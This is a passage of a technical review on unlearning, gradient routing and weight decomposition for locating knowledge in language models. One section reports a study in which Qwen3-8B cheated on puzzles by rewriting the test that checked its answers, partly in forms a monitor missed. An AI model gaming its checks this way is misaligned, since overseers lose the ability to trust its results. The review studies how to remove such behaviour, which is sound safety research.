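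The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come from location alone. A fairer comparison would use the oracle's objective to train only an equal number of randomly chosen weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then retrain both models.

Ablation provides some further support for the idea that the weights storing the knowledge matter. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examined hundreds of vectors, each encoding one concept, in the weights of two models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and worked mostly by stopping the model from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

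### Choosing the location before training

The earlier experiments with known locations added facts to a finished model, but a researcher can also decide where a whole field of knowledge will go before training begins. In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient for every weight, and all the weights change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the training text. Where the mask is zero, the text contributes nothing to learning, but the model still uses all of its weights to make the prediction.

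They first tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons to some MLP blocks before training. On chosen tokens in the forest stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those blocks, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons would do the learning. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

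A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, shows how much that repair can matter. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much deleting those neurons raised the loss.

| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining on two virology texts |
|---|---|---|
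| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The first column shows that the deletion harmed performance on general text more than on virology. A selective loss appeared only after 32 training steps on general text and 20 more on the virology texts. This loss was a rise in perplexity of about 20% on virology and 3% on general text. An ordinary ablation test would therefore have found general damage, even though the researchers knew where they had sent the virology updates. The rest of the network had apparently come to depend on the deleted neurons.

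Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence with selective gradient masking, which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target field and treats each training text according to its label.

| Label | Prediction uses | Text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Target field | All weights | Reserved weights only |
| Other fields | All weights except the reserved ones, which count as zero | Other weights only |
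| None | All weights | All weights |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model had already been trained to work without them on the texts labelled as other fields, so the deletion disrupts it less. Shilov and colleagues also mask the gradients of the weights themselves. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations in a few layers, which still let some of the target text change weights outside the reserved part.

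### Where unlabelled text settles

Routing is useful mainly because labels miss some of the target texts. If labels were perfect, a developer could leave all the target texts out of the training data, which is called data filtering. Cloud and colleagues noticed that the network tends to learn unlabelled text of the same kind in the reserved part too, and named this absorption.

They suggest that labelled texts first create useful features in the reserved part, and that these features then help the model predict similar texts without labels. This would reduce the error and leave less for other weights to learn. The remaining updates would also tend to strengthen the features that are already active.

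Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million parameters that learned from stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the target, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer reserved for it. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all of the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define

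leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

which here is less than 1%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because every text the filter misses teaches the model in the normal way. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest in this comparison was the one with 64 million parameters.

The gradients fit this explanation. When the researchers turned off all masking in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than in the others. The difference between the two languages was smaller in the other weights, so the size of the updates does not fully explain the low leakage.

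Absorption can also draw in material that nobody wants to delete. Cloud and colleagues trained another model in which updates from the token "California" could pass through only one number in the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so deleting it might also damage knowledge of other states.

### Biology and the fields around it

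Shilov and colleagues tested the removal of a broader field, biology, by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They deleted the model's reserved weights and compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

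The model with deleted weights was worse at biology than either filtered model, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that the weak filter lets through and that absorption partly confines to the reserved weights. On history, culture and geography, the model with deleted weights did slightly worse than one trained normally on everything. The difference was about what 5% less training would cause.

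Deleting the reserved weights harmed performance in the adjacent fields of medicine, chemistry and the environment more than the weak filter did, which left out only biology articles, and less than the filter that also left out articles on those fields. But the weak filter made the model worse in these fields than normal training did, even though it removed none of their articles. Some damage to adjacent fields therefore comes from not knowing biology, and even a perfectly precise deletion would cause it.

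When researchers score an ablation, they usually count any loss on a neighbouring task as a sign that they removed too much. A model that never learned the target is a better standard, because it shows how well a model can do the neighbouring task without the target. The average over three subjects may still obscure a large loss in one of them, such as in the parts of medicine closest to biology.

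### How long biology took to return

The researchers then retrained each model on half biology text and half other text and counted the steps until its loss on biology matched the normally trained model's.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights deleted | 350 | 92 million |

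The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model with deleted weights needed about two thirds of that amount to relearn the subject, so it was learning almost from the beginning. The model treated with RMU needed only a tenth of the original amount.

This test retrains the model on the same field that it measures, so the only evidence is how fast the model relearns. Deeb and Roger had objected that such tests lack a baseline, and the filtered models provide one. But relearning speed alone does not establish what the weights contain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that models holding the same information can relearn at different rates.

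The model with deleted weights may also resist retraining partly because it is weaker in general. It was slightly worse at everything, so Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general level. In the later stages of retraining, its progress matched that of the weakly filtered model. By this comparison, it is about as resistant as a model that never read the biology articles, and still far more resistant than one treated with RMU.

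In the earlier forest experiment, filtering resisted retraining best when every forest story was labeled. Routing did no better than RMU once Cloud and colleagues accounted for general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories, but the routed model did worse on other stories.

Filtering has improved too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so it keeps more of the useful text. *DETER* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that token filtering also tolerates wrong labels if the model gets enough training. Routing's advantage over the best available filter is therefore less certain than its advantage over the document filters that Shilov and colleagues used.

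### Larger models and a learned behaviour

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several fields at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. The method adds a small MLP module to each layer for each field, so one model can run with any combination of modules switched on. In a model with 800 million parameters, the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a field's modules had nearly the same effect as leaving the field out of training, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with half a million tokens of retraining as it was to teach to a model trained without it. This similarity held as the models grew. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

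In an experiment by Roland and colleagues, a model trained without any stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as a normal model does after 65% of its training. The model with the module for these stories switched off predicted them as well as a normal model does after 61%. Because a model can learn about a topic from other text, researchers testing whether knowledge is gone should not expect performance to fall to zero.

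Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to a behaviour, cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor detected one form of cheating and missed two others. Whenever the monitor flagged an attempt, the researchers applied the update only to a set of added neurons, which they deleted after training.

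Before deletion, the model used the detectable form of cheating in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated in any form. When the researchers trained the same added neurons without routing and then deleted them, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. The deleted part has the same size and position in both models, so the difference must come from what training put there. The low rate in the model trained with routing shows that it largely stopped cheating, but a retraining test would be needed to show whether it could quickly learn to cheat again.

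### A known answer for ablation tests

Researchers could use models trained in this way to check methods for locating knowledge in ordinary models. In the Wikipedia model, for example, they could run attribution patching on biology questions before deleting anything, and count how many of the reserved heads and neurons it ranks at the top. They could then delete the top-ranked parts in one copy of the model and the reserved parts in another, and compare the losses on biology, medicine and history. Retraining both copies would show whether the method had found the knowledge or only a place where it could be blocked. The benchmark with passages written into known weights allows a similar check for single sentences, while routed models allow it for a whole field and its neighbours.

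Even here, the answer is not perfectly known, because unlabelled text can change every weight. In the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues also let half of the updates from the special fields reach the shared weights. The reserved part works with the rest of the network whenever the model reads text from the target field. Deleting it can show that it is necessary, but biology also depends on general skills, such as reading a sentence, that lie elsewhere in the network.

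A method that passes this check may still fail on an ordinary model. The routed model was trained to hold the target knowledge in a small, separate part and to work without that part. Ordinary training does neither, and may spread a field of knowledge across weights that many other fields share. Because the routed model is an easier case, a method that fails there is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

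The difficulty remains when routing is applied to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of models that had already learned it. Masking gradients kept new target text from changing the original parts but did not affect the knowledge already in them. With masking alone, the measure of target knowledge left outside the removable parts was 68.4%. Adding two mechanisms, one to erase target knowledge from the original parts and one to send target text to the removable parts, lowered it only to 64.3%.

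## Weight components defined by what happens when they are ablated

In most of the cases so far, researchers located parts of a network by one method and then ablated them to check the result. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators use ablation to find the parts. They split a language model's weights into pieces and train the pieces so that, on any given text, most of them can be removed in any combination and the model still works. The same requirement can serve as a test for circuits, and some that look complete fail it badly.

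### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, has two predecessors. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divided a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so that each part is as simple as possible and as few as possible are needed for any one input. That method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a more practical version, which tests the parts by removing random amounts of them. Adversarial parameter decomposition adds a search for the most damaging removal.

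The method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term uvᵀ is a weight component, or piece for short. As in the curvature edit, v is the piece's input pattern and u is its output pattern. Here the patterns come from training, and a matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. The remainder is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its pieces, and training keeps it small.

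A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece an importance score between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and a score of 0 means that it doesn't. To test the scores, the researchers multiply each piece by

mask = importance + (1 − importance) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while a piece with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's predictions should hardly change, whatever the values of r.

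Training adjusts the pieces and the scores together to meet this requirement. It also penalises high scores, so that as few pieces as possible matter at each token. Another penalty is higher for one piece that matters at half of all tokens than for two pieces that each matter at a quarter of them. This favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

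A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unneeded pieces together and check that the predictions stay the same. However, two pieces that each affect the output can pass this test if they cancel each other. For example, if piece A adds 3 to the logit of the right word and piece B subtracts 3, removing both leaves that logit unchanged.

| Pieces present | Logit of the right word |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5 |
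| Neither | 5 |
| A only | 8 |
| B only | 2 |

Removing A and B together changes nothing, so the simpler test would label both as unneeded. But removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so both count as needed if unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination.

The test is strict even about a pair of pieces with no net effect, because if it allowed such cancellation, it would also accept mechanisms that don't exist. For example, a matrix that consists of the single number 2 can be split into three pieces, 2, 2 and −2. If only the first piece is called important for one text, and only the second for another, removing the other two pieces leaves the correct total of 2 in each case. Each text then appears to have its own mechanism, although the matrix does the same thing to both. The stricter test rejects this split because it also removes the unimportant pieces separately. On the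 first text, removing only the −2 gives a total of 4, and removing only the second piece gives 0.

The same trick could cover a whole training set, with one invented component per text. The result would reproduce every training output perfectly but explain nothing about how the model works.

### Searching for a damaging combination

There are too many combinations to test them all. Just 40 unneeded pieces can be kept or removed in about a trillion ways, and random draws will probably miss the few combinations that do the most damage. So the researchers also search for damaging values of r. At each step, they calculate how a small change in each value would affect the predictions, then move all the values in the direction that changes the predictions most. When they trained a decomposition without this search and ran the search afterward, they found combinations that made the model worse than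 random guessing.

The method was applied to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. It split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at a given token.

The model's loss on ordinary text was 2.72 with every piece present, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The loss rose to 2.94 with only the important pieces present, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This increase appeared without a search for damaging combinations, so the importance scores don't capture everything the model does.

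### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces behind this prediction, the researchers kept the decomposition fixed and trained new importance scores for this prompt. The scores only had to keep "her" probable at that point. In one version, they only removed the pieces with low scores, as many circuit studies do. In the other, they also used random values and the adversarial search.

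The first version kept only six pieces, which form two pathways. One uses the last attention layer to carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". The other makes a pronoun more probable after the verb "lost". The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Removing one piece of the first pathway from the intact model changed the top prediction to "his".

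The table gives the probability of "her" for both versions, depending on what happens to the pieces outside the circuit.

| Circuit | Others removed | Others set at random | Others set by adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are sufficient when everything else is off. But they cannot suppress the pathways that lead to other words, so the prediction collapses when the search switches on a harmful selection of the remaining pieces. Testing with random values does not reveal this weakness. A third circuit of 14 pieces, trained with random values only, also fell below 0.0005 under the search.

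The researchers expect the same problem in much of the published work on circuits, because most of it removes everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. This method may identify which parts can produce an answer, but it doesn't establish that the other parts are irrelevant. How badly the problem affects published circuits is still unknown, since the researchers demonstrated it on a few prompts in one small model.

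A circuit that does better than the full model should raise suspicion, though the training goal explains some of the improvement here. It rewarded a high probability for "her" and did not penalise going above 0.586, so even the larger circuit reached 1.000. Training the scores to match the model's original probabilities would be a fairer test of whether a circuit explains the prediction.

The larger circuit is also incomplete, since a four-step search, the same length as in training, still lowered the probability to 0.443. A longer search would probably lower it further. The figure of 150 depends on the strength of the search and on how heavily training penalises importance, so it is not a count of the parts the model uses.

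Circuits for similar prompts partly overlap. For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers found a circuit of 160 pieces, which shares 95 pieces with the princess circuit at the same positions. They also found a six-piece version, and when they ran the princess prompt with only those six pieces, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" may be the default, which a word such as "princess" overrides.

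### An angle bracket and its neighbours

Training selects pieces that the model can do without, so passing the training test is weak evidence of location, as with the trained removals described earlier. A better check is to remove pieces from the intact model and look for an effect that nobody trained for.

Given "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. Two MLP pieces contribute most to this prediction. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. If each removal cut the probability by the same factor with or without the other piece, removing both would give 0.070. The measured value is not far below that, so there is little sign of the compensation found in the name circuit.

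Some of the lost probability moved to other delimiters, such as ")". The model apparently still predicted a closing mark but had lost the information about which kind of bracket was open. The ablation therefore separates two very similar tasks, predicting one closing mark and predicting another at the same point in the same text.

The researchers give more detailed figures for another ablation, in which they removed the circuit's attention output pieces in the third layer.

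| Next token | Intact model | Pieces removed |
|---|---|---|
| > | 0.547 | 0.020 |
| ) | 0.079 | 0.279 |
| ] | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| ); | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| Total | 0.645 | 0.426 |

Removing ">" and spreading its probability over all other tokens, in proportion to their original probabilities, would already make the other marks more probable. This alone would raise ")" to about 0.17. It rose to 0.279, so closing marks gained more than their proportional share.

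Removing the corresponding pieces in the second layer did broader damage. The probability of ">" fell to 0.015, and the most probable next token became the end of the text, at only 0.056. The two ablations harmed the target prediction about equally, but only the one in the later layer left related predictions intact.

All of this comes from a single prompt. To show that the pieces are specific to angle brackets, the researchers would need to remove them on prompts such as "( u , v" and check that the model still closes the round bracket. Ablating random pieces from the same matrices would also help.

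The second-layer pieces also provide the best argument for the adversarial test. When the researchers removed them from the bracket circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000, which wrongly suggested that the pieces were dispensable. When the adversarial search controlled the outside pieces instead, the probability fell to 0.021. This was close to the 0.015 that resulted from removing the same pieces from the otherwise intact model, so the adversarial test matched the real ablation better than ordinary masking did.

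On the same prompt, removing nearly all of the circuit's attention output pieces in the last layer lowered the probability of ">" only to 0.498, but removing one remaining piece destroyed the prediction. The researchers think this piece mainly sets the typical size of later activations. They see an advantage in ablating weights because no one has to choose a replacement value for the activations. But removing a piece is the same as setting its output to zero, so, as with zero ablation, a large loss may still come from deleting a constant that later layers rely on.

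### Pieces that cross attention heads

A piece of an attention matrix can span several heads, and ablating whole heads cannot detect this. In the second layer, the researchers found two pieces that together make tokens attend to the text just before them. One is part of the query matrix, which is applied to the attending token, and the other is part of the key matrix, which is applied to the earlier tokens it can attend to. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the query matrix hardly changed the average attention.

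These two pieces are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token, since there would be no text on which it used only some of them.

Another component in the same layer shows why activity is a poor guide to importance. It activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when "it" or "there" comes before the verb. After "she" or "they", it is just as active, but the earlier tokens contain no matching signal, so removing the component has little effect. A method that ranks parts by activation would wrongly list it as important in this second case too.

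### Is the worst case too strict?

Even when a decomposition is good, an unrestricted search can find ablations that damage the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 idle pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit by chance. Together they nearly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 or −1. If the search removes every negative one, the total rises to about 50. The researchers would like to count such pieces as unimportant, because the model is not really using them.

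To prevent this, the evaluation requires the search to use the same r for a piece throughout a batch of 128 passages. The search then has to find faults that affect many texts and cannot exploit the noise at one token. The table shows how far the predictions still moved from the original model's, measured by a divergence that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Steps of search | Divergence |
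|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps the divergence is far higher, even though the search could change only what the scores left free to vary.

The researchers believe a decomposition could be much more robust than this, but they do not know how robust it needs to be. They suggest considering the ablations someone would actually perform. A person who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the pieces that matter for biology, and that selection is very unlikely to match the noise in a text about history. The search can also remove half of a mechanism that spans two pieces, which nobody would do on purpose.

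The same caution applies to the princess circuit. That search used a single prompt, so it lacked the protection of using the same values across many texts. Some of the 150 pieces may therefore be there only to stop the search from exploiting noise. In the bracket experiment, the search agreed with a real ablation, which is reassuring but is only one comparison.

### Idle on one text, needed on another

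A component's importance score applies to one token, but deleting the component from the weights removes it for every text. A component that does nothing when the model processes a sentence about a princess may be essential for processing a computer program.

The strict criterion helps to connect the two. If one set of pieces is enough for the first text whatever happens to the other pieces, and another set is enough for the second text in the same sense, then both sets together must be enough for both texts, because each set works whether or not the other is present. Circuits found by ordinary masking can't be combined this way, since parts of one may interfere with the other. If the criterion held exactly, a researcher could list all the tokens where a piece is important and know that removing it would affect only those.

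The average component in use is important at about 2% of tokens, so removing it should barely change the model's output at the other 98%. But the tokens where a component is important may not have much in common. One component in the pathway from "princess" to "her" is important for female names and other text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, including some scientific ones. Removing it to change the model's pronouns could damage its output on scientific text. Some components also seem to serve two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input matches the component's pattern or its opposite.

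They measured side effects on text of all kinds only for their edit of emoticon predictions. Six pieces of one MLP matrix respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not to the same character elsewhere. The researchers took one of these pieces and replaced the pattern it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

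They compared the manual edit with a low-rank edit of the same matrix, trained on 10 or 947 examples. The edit trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. The edit trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The manual edit was therefore more selective only when training data were scarce.

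The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own pieces. They also measured success only where the edited piece is active, which leaves out emoticons that the model handles through the other five pieces. They measured side effects only where the edited piece is unimportant, so losing any use it has outside emoticons would not count as damage.

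The pieces also vary between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the best match for a piece had an average similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.01. They suggest there may be many equally valid ways to split the same weights. In the method's favour, the number of pieces in use stayed about the same when the researchers provided from half to four times the original number. A claim that one piece produces emoticons would be stronger if a second run found a piece whose removal had the same effects.

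### Tests on larger models

When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results published in September 2026 are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method. Their method links each piece of the matrix to a feature of the model's activations, much like a sparse autoencoder feature, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output.

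In the first of two tests, they gave a language model four examples where a piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Random guessing gives a score of 0.2. In the second, they chose a feature from a separate sparse autoencoder, deleted the pieces with the largest estimated effect on it, and divided the change in that feature by the change in all other features. They then divided this ratio by the same ratio for random pieces, so a score of 1 means the deletion was no more selective than a random one.

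| Model | Intruder test: adversarial method | Intruder test: Cao and colleagues | Deletion test: adversarial method | Deletion test: Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, the judge found almost nothing in common among the texts where an adversarial piece was active. In all three models, deleting the adversarial pieces was no more selective than deleting random ones.

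The comparison's setup favors the newer method. The deletion test measures features at the output of the matrix, and Cao and colleagues train their pieces on activation features and on that same output. The adversarial method instead evaluates pieces by their effect on the model's final predictions, which could stay the same while many features change. It also needs careful tuning for each new model, so poor settings might explain part of the result. But none of this easily explains why the pieces were so hard to interpret in the larger models. The judge still did little better than chance when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance scores, a change that had greatly improved results in the original study.

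Cao and colleagues tried adding the ablation requirements to the newer method but left them out because they often made the results worse. The method's components may be easier to interpret and more selective when deleted, but its training does not ensure that the supposedly idle ones can be removed in any combination, which is the property that motivated the adversarial method.

They also split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the name circuit. When they deleted a pair of pieces from the weights of one S-inhibition head, its attention to the repeated name became much weaker. To connect the pair to the task, a researcher would also need to measure how the deletion affects the model's choice of name and its performance on other tasks. Running the adversarial search on the remaining pieces would show whether the pieces in the proposed circuit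 are enough to keep the right name ranked first.
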